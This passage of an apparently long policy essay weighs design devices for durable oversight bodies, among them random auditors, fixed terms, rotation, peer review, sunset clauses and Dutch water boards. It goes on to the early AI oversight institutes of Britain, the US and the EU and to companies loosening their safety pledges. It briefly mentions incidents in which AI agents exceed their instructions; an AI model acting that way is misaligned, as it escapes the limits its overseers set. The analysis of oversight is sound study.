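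The Energy Department's clean-up office is a more worrying example, because its own documents had already linked shortages to harm. In 2024, when 17% of its posts were vacant, GAO found that staff shortages had contributed to missed safety inspections and to accidents such as fires and radiation leaks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026). The office may have exaggerated the link, since blaming shortages for its failures could help it get more staff. But staffing has since become much worse. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that the office was 659 people short of the 1,515 it had said it needed. In fiscal year 2025 it lost 14 nuclear engineers and had 19 left, of whom eight could retire by 2030. Across the office, 312 of the 409 people who left that year went under a government scheme that encouraged staff to resign. If a new project director at Hanford needs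 ten years to qualify, one who joined in 2026 will be ready in 2036.

### Do retention methods work?

Agencies use several methods to preserve experienced staff's knowledge, but they seldom check whether the methods work. GAO found that the NRC had no measures of whether its new hiring and pay powers were helping it recruit and keep staff. An agency that cannot tell whether its incentives keep staff from leaving is unlikely to know how much their successors have learned.

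Exit interviews are cheap and probably preserve the least knowledge. The NRC gave supervisors "knowledge management toolkits" during the recent departures to help them collect information quickly. An interviewer can learn where the files are, whom to call at a particular plant and why the agency once rejected a valve, but is much less likely to learn what made an old inspector uneasy about a pump, because the inspector may not be able to explain it. An agency could measure the value of these interviews by giving the notes to half of its new reviewers and comparing how both groups review the same old case.

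Archives last longer than interviews and also record what people thought at the time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) reports that the laboratory employs librarians, archivists and historians to look after its classified collection, and that they have been digitising weapons data. Fogbank shows the harm of having few records. Good records still leave a great deal to learn, as they did for the Soviet bomb project, which had a detailed description of the design.

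Searching such archives with AI should make written knowledge easier to find and could save a new reviewer weeks of reading, but there is no good public evidence yet that it improves her judgement. AI cannot find what nobody wrote down, and a novice would find it hard to notice when it has given her a procedure that the agency has abandoned. If a tool is right nine times in ten, an expert will catch most of the errors, while someone who relies on it because the experts have left may catch none. The tool is therefore most useful to experts, although they need it least, and an agency should buy it while its experts are still there to correct it.

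Simulators have better evidence, mainly from medicine, where researchers can run controlled trials. In 2011 David Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies of simulator training for health workers and found large improvements in knowledge and skill compared with no training, and smaller ones in patients' outcomes. Simulators work best where the designers know how the real system behaves, as with a surgical stitch or a familiar reactor fault. They prepare staff less well for events the designers have not imagined. A simulator built from the Rasmussen study's list of accidents would not have included the sequence at Three Mile Island.

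Mentoring has the best theoretical support, because tacit knowledge passes between people who work together. Mackenzie and Spinardi noted that even experienced laboratory scientists sometimes need face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to master a procedure. This explains why mentoring should help, but it doesn't show how much a particular scheme achieves. Mentoring also needs experienced staff, and the NRC recruited its largest group of apprentices in 2026, after most of the 510 departures. Some former employees were returning, and they might be more useful as teachers than as reviewers.

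People also lose skills they do not use. In a 1998 review, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that the loss grew with the time since people last practised, and was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. An experienced reviewer who has not examined a new reactor design for 15 years may therefore have less to teach than her record suggests. The NRC lets staff pass an exam instead of taking a refresher course. They did so nearly 7,000 times in a year, saving about half an hour each time, or roughly two people's annual work in total. Passing the exam shows that they remember the material, but it gives them no practice in using it.

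Fogbank is the most direct evidence that people keep or regain a skill by practising it. Work in the pilot plant taught the staff things that the surviving records had not. In 2008 the NNSA also paid $24 million to keep its idle assembly plant ready for a year, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. The sum was large, but the agency had just learned what it cost to let a skill lapse and then try to recover it.

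## Design devices and the evidence for them

Legislatures use many devices against capture and neglect but seldom check whether the devices work. Carpenter and Moss think such devices can limit capture, and complain that observers are often quicker to denounce a captured agency than to ask how to prevent capture. The strongest evidence for any of these devices comes from a pollution experiment in India.

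### Auditors the polluter does not choose

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported bad readings risked losing the client. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

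Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. They assigned each of the 233 plants a random auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

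Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers repeated these measurements, 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Auditors seem to have invented many results just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. About 73% of their particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings did.

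The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met its limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, so the plants had reason to fear an honest report.

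Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010, and comparisons within the same firm gave similar results, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors. Some cheating continued under the new rules, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

The higher fee was about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the old average price, or roughly $200,000 a year for all 473 plants, not counting the repeat measurements. That is cheap for a large cut in pollution. But Duflo and her colleagues tested the changes as a single package, so they could not tell which parts mattered most. The parts probably depend on one another. Random assignment would do little if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements, and repeat checks would be a weak threat if plants could still choose lenient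 auditors.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted repeat checks and random assignment, which software now carries out. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* described these reforms as "part of those tested". India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Nobody has shown that the trial's effect persists when a government adopts only some of the tested reforms or runs them without researchers watching.

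This design suits a guardian whose inspectors take measurements that someone else can repeat, such as the height of a dike, the depth of a crack or the weight of plutonium in a can. If each plant has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor with ten plants would escape all checks only about 11% of the time. The design helps less with a judgement such as the yearly chance of an accident, although an independent team could still repeat the calculations behind it.

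Treaty inspectorates work under nearly the opposite rule. A state can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's core group of experienced inspectors in the country. Random assignment would weaken that power, so the states that most need inspecting would probably resist it.

### Fixed terms and legal independence

Repeat checks do not protect a regulator from its own government. Legislatures try to provide that protection by giving an agency's leaders fixed terms, reserving seats for both parties or exempting the agency's budget from the president's control.

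Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated how such protections affected the survival of 416 American government agencies created between 1946 and 1997. An agency whose leaders had fixed terms had about a 35% chance of lasting 50 years, against 25% for one without them. This was his weakest result, and the chance that it is a fluke is not negligible. Exemption from the White House's budget review had a larger effect, and exempt agencies had about a 60% chance of lasting that long, against 20% for others. Agencies with reserved seats for both parties were more than twice as likely to last 50 years as those without.

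Lewis attributed this to Congress, which has less reason to close an agency that presidents cannot steer away from what Congress wants. An agency that drifted in a direction Congress liked would therefore survive just as well.

Fixed terms may delay presidential control only briefly. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's finding that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments in about two years on average. The board has five members with staggered five-year terms, so one seat normally falls vacant each year. A president who inherits two sympathetic members needs only one opposing member's seat to fall vacant to gain a majority. Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, presidents can gain control faster at most American regulators by dismissing members.

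In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks' legal independence with their independence in practice across 72 countries. In rich countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear relationship with inflation, but inflation was higher where governors were replaced more often. Short average tenure among a nuclear regulator's heads may likewise be a better indicator of its independence than its statute.

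Independence can also put a new body at greater risk of closure. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 American bodies created in President Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Bodies outside any existing department were more likely to be closed at first and became safer than the others only after about five and a half years. Bodies run by a board followed a similar pattern, with the change at about six and a half years. The sample is small and comes from one emergency, but the result makes sense, because a new body without a parent department has few allies. A government could start a guardian inside an established ministry and make it independent later. It would have to write the date of separation into the law, since a ministry rarely gives up a useful agency willingly.

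The main drawback of legal protection is that it shields bad regulators as well as good ones. If nobody can dismiss a commissioner for an honest finding, it is also hard to dismiss one for laziness.

### Cooling-off periods and rotation

Cooling-off rules reduce what an official can gain from an industry job by delaying it. Suppose a job would pay an inspector $50,000 a year more than her present one for the ten years before she retires. A two-year ban would cut her gain from $500,000 to $400,000, which is still a strong temptation, so a short ban offers only modest protection. A longer ban protects better but deters more skilled recruits.

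Staff rotation is meant to break up the personal ties and repeated dealings that make both favours and shared assumptions easier. In a 2004 laboratory experiment, the economist Klaus Abbink had some players act as companies and others as officials. When he re-matched the pairs at random in every round, companies offered smaller bribes and officials made fewer bad decisions in return for bribes. The players had no plant to learn about, so the experiment could not measure how much knowledge an institution loses when it rotates staff.

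Gujarat's old audit rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still filed false reports, because each plant also chose its next auditor. Rotating auditors does little if the inspected company can pick the replacement.

The IAEA's usual seven-year limit on staff goes further than rotation, since inspectors must leave the agency, not just the country they inspect. The limit spreads posts among member states and prevents a permanent corps of officials, who might come to serve themselves. It also leaves the agency with less experienced inspectors. An inspectorate of 280 people who all serve seven years must replace 40 of them every year, and the average inspector has three and a half years' experience. With 20-year careers, it would replace 14 a year, and the average would be ten years. If a newcomer takes a year to become useful, the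 inspectorate has 40 trainees at any time under the seven-year limit, instead of 14.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids much of this loss. Inspectors who work full time at a reactor must leave that site after at most seven years, but they can stay with the agency and apply their experience elsewhere. An international inspectorate could likewise move a skilled inspector to a new group of countries after seven years, though member states that want posts for their own nationals might object.

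### Outside reviewers

**Inspectors general** work inside American agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They choose their own investigations and have a legal right to the agency's records, so they are well placed to uncover drift that its managers would prefer not to discuss. The NRC's inspector general reconstructed the Davis-Besse decision, but he could only report his findings, most of which the commissioners rejected. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than their role suggests. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal that September but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

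**Peer-review missions** bring in engineers and regulators from other countries for a week or two. The IAEA organises them for both plants and regulators. The visitors can spot decay that insiders have stopped noticing, and the missions cost little. However, a government must invite the mission, and the visitors belong to the same profession as their hosts and may share their assumptions.

In 2007 such a mission examined Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA. It judged that NISA was effectively independent of the part of the economy ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggested that the law could make this clearer. Four years later the Fukushima accident exposed how dependent NISA had been. The mission had looked at organisation charts and legal duties, where the problem was hard to see. It would have learned more from the file on one disputed tsunami estimate.

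**The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)** is the American utilities' own safety body. Every two years or so, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends weeks at each plant and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the assembled chief executives, which embarrasses those whose plants did poorly. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

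In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why competitors would agree to this. After Three Mile Island, every utility knew that an accident at the worst plant could close all the others. Rees also described how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his complaints to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. On this evidence, the private institute's disapproval had the most effect after a public regulator had already acted.

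The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the drop, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and nobody has separated the two effects. INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse while acid was eating into the reactor's lid and did not find the hole.

INPO's main drawback is its secrecy. Managers speak more openly to reviewers who won't publish, but residents can't use the grades to press for repairs. The arrangement also depends on one company's failure hurting all the others. Chemical manufacturers or software firms may have less reason to discipline one another if their customers can easily switch to a rival.

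### A seat for the public

In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for regulatory capture that they called tripartism. A public-interest group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. A company would then have to win over both the agency and the group, and an official who let a violation pass would know that someone else could act on it. To keep the group from being captured too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

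The case for including outside groups in oversight rests mostly on a theoretical model. France's local information commissions are a partial example. Each nuclear site has one, made up of elected officials, environmental groups, trade unions and experts. The commissions can question the operator and commission their own studies, but the regulator alone decides what to enforce. They have worked for decades without paralysing the industry, though this doesn't show that they make reactors safer.

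A seat for the public should help most against cognitive capture, because a member who doesn't share the engineers' background is more likely to ask why they believe something. It is weaker against a company that hides information. A group with equal access to the regulator's file will not see what the company left out, so it would need money for its own tests. Some guardians also hold secrets that they can't share widely, such as how a warhead works. A group that opposes the whole industry may also use its rights to delay everything.

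### Duplicate bodies

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that reformers were wrong to treat overlapping agencies as waste. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts, and he thought governments could do the same with agencies. If two inspectorates each miss a fault once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only once in 10,000 times. A single inspectorate would have to be 100 times less likely to miss a fault to match them.

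Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, disputed the comparison in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites. People know that they have backups, so guards may relax because others are on duty, as the crews at Minot skipped checks that three other groups were supposed to repeat. Managers may also feel safe enough to take more risks. A single cause can disable both bodies at once. If 10% of each inspectorate's failures come from a shared cause, such as reliance on the same faulty data, both will miss about 11 faults in 10,000 instead of one. In Sagan's own example, extra guards can make theft more likely, because each one is another insider who could help the thieves.

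Before 2011, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to double-check NISA's reviews, but both bodies relied on the utilities for expertise, so the second check added little. The American weapons laboratories are a better example of the duplication Landau had in mind. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have competed since the 1950s, and each has designed its own warheads, so each can criticise the other's work knowledgeably.

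Landau and Sagan can both be right, since a second body is more valuable the less it shares with the first. Two inspectorates with different data, staff and funders are worth their cost. If a government can't afford both, it would do better to spend the money on repeating a random sample of the first inspectorate's measurements, as in Gujarat. That also makes shirking harder, because mistakes can be traced to the team that made them.

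### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends an agency or a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to counter rigidity and drift by forcing politicians to ask whether the agency is still useful. Colorado adopted sunset clauses for its state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. By 1990 around a third of them had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much time.

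Among the New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied, the 11 with a sunset clause lasted 22 years on average and the other 52 lasted 30. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other features. Politicians evidently renew agencies they had promised to close. Boin and colleagues suggest that a sunset clause may even protect a young agency, since opponents see little point in attacking something that will soon end.

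A sunset clause is dangerous for a guardian institution because the agency must win a majority on a set date, when the public may have forgotten the hazard. If renewal comes up every ten years and has a 95% chance of success each time, the agency has about a 77% chance of surviving five renewals. Each vote also gives the regulated industry an opportunity to demand concessions. The body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

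Legislatures can also let an agency lapse by accident. In 2019 Texas lawmakers failed to pass a bill renewing the state's plumbing board, and the governor had to extend it by emergency order. A safer version would require the same regular review but let the agency continue unless the legislature voted to close it.

### A yearly signature

The directors of the three American weapons laboratories must each write an annual letter stating whether the warheads in their care are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. President Clinton introduced the practice in 1995, when he decided to support a test ban, and Congress later put it into law. The head of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, writes a separate assessment. The energy and defense secretaries may add comments but must send the letters to the president unaltered.

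This procedure works against both decay and politicization. A director has to sign a judgement every year, so she cannot easily leave a worsening problem for her successor. Officials who would prefer a different answer cannot soften her judgement before it reaches the president. The law also requires the laboratories to use "red teams", groups of experts who challenge the assessments.

The evidence for the annual assessment is thin. The directors have reported every year that testing isn't needed, but they could be expected to do so whether the stockpile was healthy or the assessment had become a ritual. They also run organisations that depend on government contracts. Their letters would be more informative if they also had to report how many of their scientists' blind predictions had failed that year. The assessment takes up much of skilled staff's time each year, but much of that work also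 serves as training.

### The Dutch water boards

Few guardians have lasted longer than the Dutch water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century. They maintain dikes, pump water out of low-lying land and treat sewage. They levy their own taxes, which supply most of their income, and residents elect most of their members every four years. Turnout was about a quarter in 2008, when people voted by post. It rose above half by 2023, after the government moved the vote to the same day as provincial elections.

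On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the boards' dikes in the south-west of the country and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned for years that many dikes were too low. There were then about 2,500 boards, many of them too small to employ a proper engineer. Taxes and local democracy had kept the boards in existence but had not kept all of them competent. The government responded by building large sea barriers and merging the boards, and there are now 21.

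The Netherlands added regular testing after high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes in 1995. A 1996 law required the water boards to test the main dikes against national standards every five years, and the interval is now 12 years. In the 2011 round, about a third of the main defences fell short. A sound test should produce such a result after decades in which standards and knowledge had changed, and a programme that never failed a dike would be more worrying.

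Dutch water boards test their own dikes, and a national inspectorate reviews the results. When a main dike fails its test, the national government normally pays half the cost of strengthening it, all the boards together pay another 40%, and the board itself pays 10%. A board that reports a weak dike needing €50 million of work therefore pays €5 million. Because others pay most of the bill, a board has less reason to hide a weak dike than polluters had to hide bad readings in Gujarat, where Duflo and her colleagues found false reports and a polluter paid for every bad reading. The arrangement also tempts boards to ask for more work than they need, which is one reason for the 10% share.

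The tests can still miss a hazard that nobody has included in them. In August 2003 a canal dike at Wilnis, near Utrecht, slid away during a drought because the peat inside it had dried out and become too light to hold back the water. The national tests did not cover this secondary dike, and engineers had worried far more about storms than about dry summers.

The Dutch boards' own taxes are not enough to explain their success, since the Orleans Levee Board had its own property tax too. The Dutch boards differ in having voters who can remove their members, a numerical standard that a dike either meets or fails, and a source of money to repair dikes that fail it. Their pumps also run every day, so decay soon leaves fields wet. Finding out which of these features matters most would require comparing several countries with different combinations of them, and most of the world's flood boards are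 much younger than the Dutch ones.

Elections also have a drawback. Farmers have long been influential on the boards and tend to want low water levels, which let heavy machinery onto the fields but make peat land sink. Dutch law still reserves a few seats for farmers and nature conservation that are not filled by election.

### Venice's water magistracy

The Venetian Republic appointed special officials for the waters of its lagoon in 1501. Rivers were filling the lagoon with silt, which threatened the city's harbour and natural defence. The republic's rulers lived in the city, so they were exposed to this hazard themselves. Over the next two centuries the magistracy and its engineers diverted several large rivers around the lagoon, which is still open water largely because of this work.

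The Republic fell in 1797. In 1907 the Italian state created a new water magistracy for Venice, which had the old name but was under the ministry of public works in Rome. In 1984 Italy gave a single consortium of construction companies the sole right to study, design and build the lagoon's defences, and put the magistracy in charge of supervising it. The main result was MOSE, a system of 78 movable gates that cost more than €5 billion.

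In June 2014 police arrested 35 people in a bribery investigation into the project. Prosecutors alleged that the consortium had paid two former presidents of the magistracy, one of whom later accepted a plea bargain. The government abolished the magistracy within weeks and moved its duties to another office of the ministry.

The magistracy dealt with one company for 30 years over huge sums, and these are the conditions in which collusion is most likely. It also relied on the consortium's own studies of the lagoon. Competitive contracts and a separate research institute would have reduced both problems. Rotating the supervisors would have too, but they would have been less skilled. A sunset clause would probably have changed nothing, because politicians also had much to gain from the project.

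The gates have protected Venice since October 2020, so corruption did not make the engineering useless, but it added to the expense and delayed the work by years. In November 2019, with the gates still unfinished, the city had its highest flood since 1966. In 2020 Italy passed a law for a new lagoon authority, which suggests that Venice still needed one after the old authority, which shared the blame for the corruption, was abolished.

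### La Porte and Keller's conditions

In their 1996 work on institutional constancy, Todd La Porte and Ann Keller listed the conditions they thought a long-lived guardian institution would need, and offered them as hypotheses for research.

Four of the conditions concern political will. The institution's formal goals should commit it to the spirit of the original agreement, and its most respected leaders should repeat that commitment to their staff. Its norms should encourage each generation to pass the commitment on to the next. Outside regulators and watchdog groups should press the institution to honor the commitment.

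The others concern the organization itself. It needs the skill to stay constant and rewards for the people who do that work. It needs money to pass technical knowledge from one generation of staff to the next, and analysts who study how present decisions will affect the distant future. It must also be able to detect early signs of failure and ensure that someone will repair the damage.

Some of these conditions nearly restate the constancy they are supposed to explain. An institution whose norms make commitments last across generations is already constant, so that condition gives a founder little guidance on what to build. The conditions about outside pressure, training money, early detection and repair are more useful, because an auditor could check whether an institution meets them. The Dutch boards meet the repair condition unusually well. Most other guardians can report a weakness but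 have no money set aside to fix it.

Of La Porte and Keller's demands, the one for studies of the distant future has the least support from the devices governments use. Inspections, audits and directors' letters all cover the present condition of a plant or stockpile. None requires a regulator to ask who will understand the plant in 40 years.

| Device | Main target | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
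| Random auditors, common fund and repeat checks | Capture and false reporting | Higher fees; works only for things that someone can measure twice |
| Fixed terms and legal protection | Politicization | Shields poor leaders too |
| Cooling-off rules | Favours through job offers | Fewer skilled recruits |
| Rotation and limits on tenure | Capture, including shared assumptions | Loss of experience |
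| Inspectors general | Drift that managers hide | Many reports, few powers |
| Peer-review missions | Decay that insiders no longer notice | False reassurance from like-minded visitors |
| Industry safety institute | Decay at individual plants | Secrecy |
| Seat for public-interest groups | Cognitive capture | Delay; risk to secrets |
| Duplicate bodies | Lapses in a single body | Shirking; double cost |
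| Sunset clauses | Ossification and drift | Abolition by accident or by industry pressure |
| Yearly signed assessments | Decay and politicization | Can become a ritual |
| Own taxes and elected boards | Loss of funds and supporters | Capture by the keenest voters |
| Regular tests with shared repair costs | Hidden decay | Pressure to ask for too much work |

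## The first AI oversight bodies, 2023–2026

Governments gave their first AI oversight bodies few of these protections. In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. Early in 2024 the European Commission created an AI Office, which can also fine companies.

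| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute | AI Office |
| Name in December 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI Office |
| Budget | About £66 million a year in 2025 | $10 million a year | About €46 million at the start |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very few | About 140 planned |
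| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | By law |

### Britain's change of name

When Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute, it promised to examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the next government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work would not change and that the new focus would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them.

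Dropping bias from its remit narrowed the institute's goal, despite what Kyle said. But the institute kept working on catastrophic risks, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The change matters more to people refused loans by biased programs than to people worried about pandemics.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ministers argued that the economy would benefit from AI only if public services and infrastructure could withstand cyber and biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports a further £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents (programs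 that carry out tasks on their own) go wrong.

The technology industry had lobbied for the institute's funding increase, according to *Budget Bytes*, published by the trade association techUK. Companies rarely ask for a better-funded inspector. They may value tests they cannot run themselves, especially those that need secret knowledge of weapons. They may also like an inspector that can't stop them from releasing anything, as Olney liked the early Interstate Commerce Commission. Their support will be more convincing if it continues after a finding delays a profitable model.

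The government also relies on the companies for help. OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American AI company, will give a new £165 million biosecurity programme up to £200 million in free use of their models. The programme is separate from the institute, and the free use costs the companies less than its face value. But a minister who depends on such gifts has a reason to avoid conflict with the companies that give them.

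People have moved in both directions between government and the AI companies. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, though he said he would give the money to charity. The institute probably could not have learned to test frontier models so quickly without hiring from the companies that made them. But its testers' skills are worth most to the few companies whose models they test, so job offers could easily influence them.

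### The American centre

The Biden administration put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. By December 2024, more than 280 organisations had joined an advisory consortium, according to the unofficial wiki EA Crux Project. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and went to work for Anthropic.

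In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he justified the change by saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This described the old institute poorly, because its standards were voluntary.

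Lutnick gave the centre six tasks, and the list, which was still on its web page in November 2026, does not contain the word "safety" (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The staff still test models for "demonstrable risks" involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But they must also assess how American AI compares with its rivals, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help to ensure American dominance of international standards.

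In this case both the goal and the method changed. The centre became partly a promoter of the industry it tests, like the old Atomic Energy Commission. Unlike the slow drift of the Air Force's bomber units, this was an open decision by an elected administration, though Congress did not vote on it. Because its name and functions both changed, the AI Safety Institute arguably ended in 2025 by Lewis's definition.

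Much of the testing survived at first. In April 2026 the centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and it also worked with the British institute, according to NIST's list of publications. The administration hired a director that month and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has also been acting director.

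The centre also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press article reprinted in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In late November the newest assessment on the centre's page was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The centre still writes guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, including sharing information publicly, for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

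The silence could mean that the centre can no longer do the tests, which would be decay. The centre could instead be sending results to officials in secret. The government may then know as much as before, but nobody outside it can check whether it acts on the findings. A budget of $10 million suggests that capacity is part of the problem. At $250,000 a year per employee, it would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

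In October the centre got its present name, after Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science and cybersecurity advisers. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

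Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The critics' fear will look exaggerated if the centre resumes publishing results, including unwelcome ones about American models.

The centre cannot require companies to hand over their models. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, companies may give the government up to 30 days of early access to their models, but officials cannot require a licence. The administration finished the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill to make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that companies would have to give their models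 to the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying service. The agency's staff have the security clearances the work needs, but they are used to publishing very little.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission gave the AI Office two jobs, to enforce the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models and to promote trustworthy European AI. These jobs conflict, but the office has had both from the start, so the conflict is not drift. The office's duties under the Act are harder to change than those of the other two bodies, because the European Parliament and the member states must vote to change the office's duties.

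The rules for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Most large developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

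The first four months provide little evidence of how firmly the office will use these powers. Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. Under a similar law for online platforms, the Commission opened its first case in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company two years later. At that speed, a case opened in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028.

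The risk of politicization is greater than this timetable suggests. The office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A commissioner who wants a trade deal may postpone a fine. EU pay scales also make it hard to hire engineers whom AI companies want, and without staff who know what to look for, the office can make little use of its legal right to examine models.

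### Promises that companies changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It said it might loosen its limits in an emergency, such as a reckless rogue state racing ahead, after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed a danger threshold without adequate protection. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause even if competitors did not, and said it would consider delaying only if it had a significant lead over them.

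Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the world might become less safe. It also promised regular public reports on risk. On this account, the goal stayed the same and only the method changed. The argument has some force, since one company's pause would not stop its rivals. But competitors already existed in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it bound Anthropic when stopping was expensive. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with a promise that Anthropic and 15 other companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below agreed limits. In two and a half years, the exception to Anthropic's pledge widened from an emergency to ordinary competition, much as NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals one flight at a time.

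OpenAI has also changed its safety commitments. In July 2023 it announced a new team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024. In April 2025 it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### The White House accord

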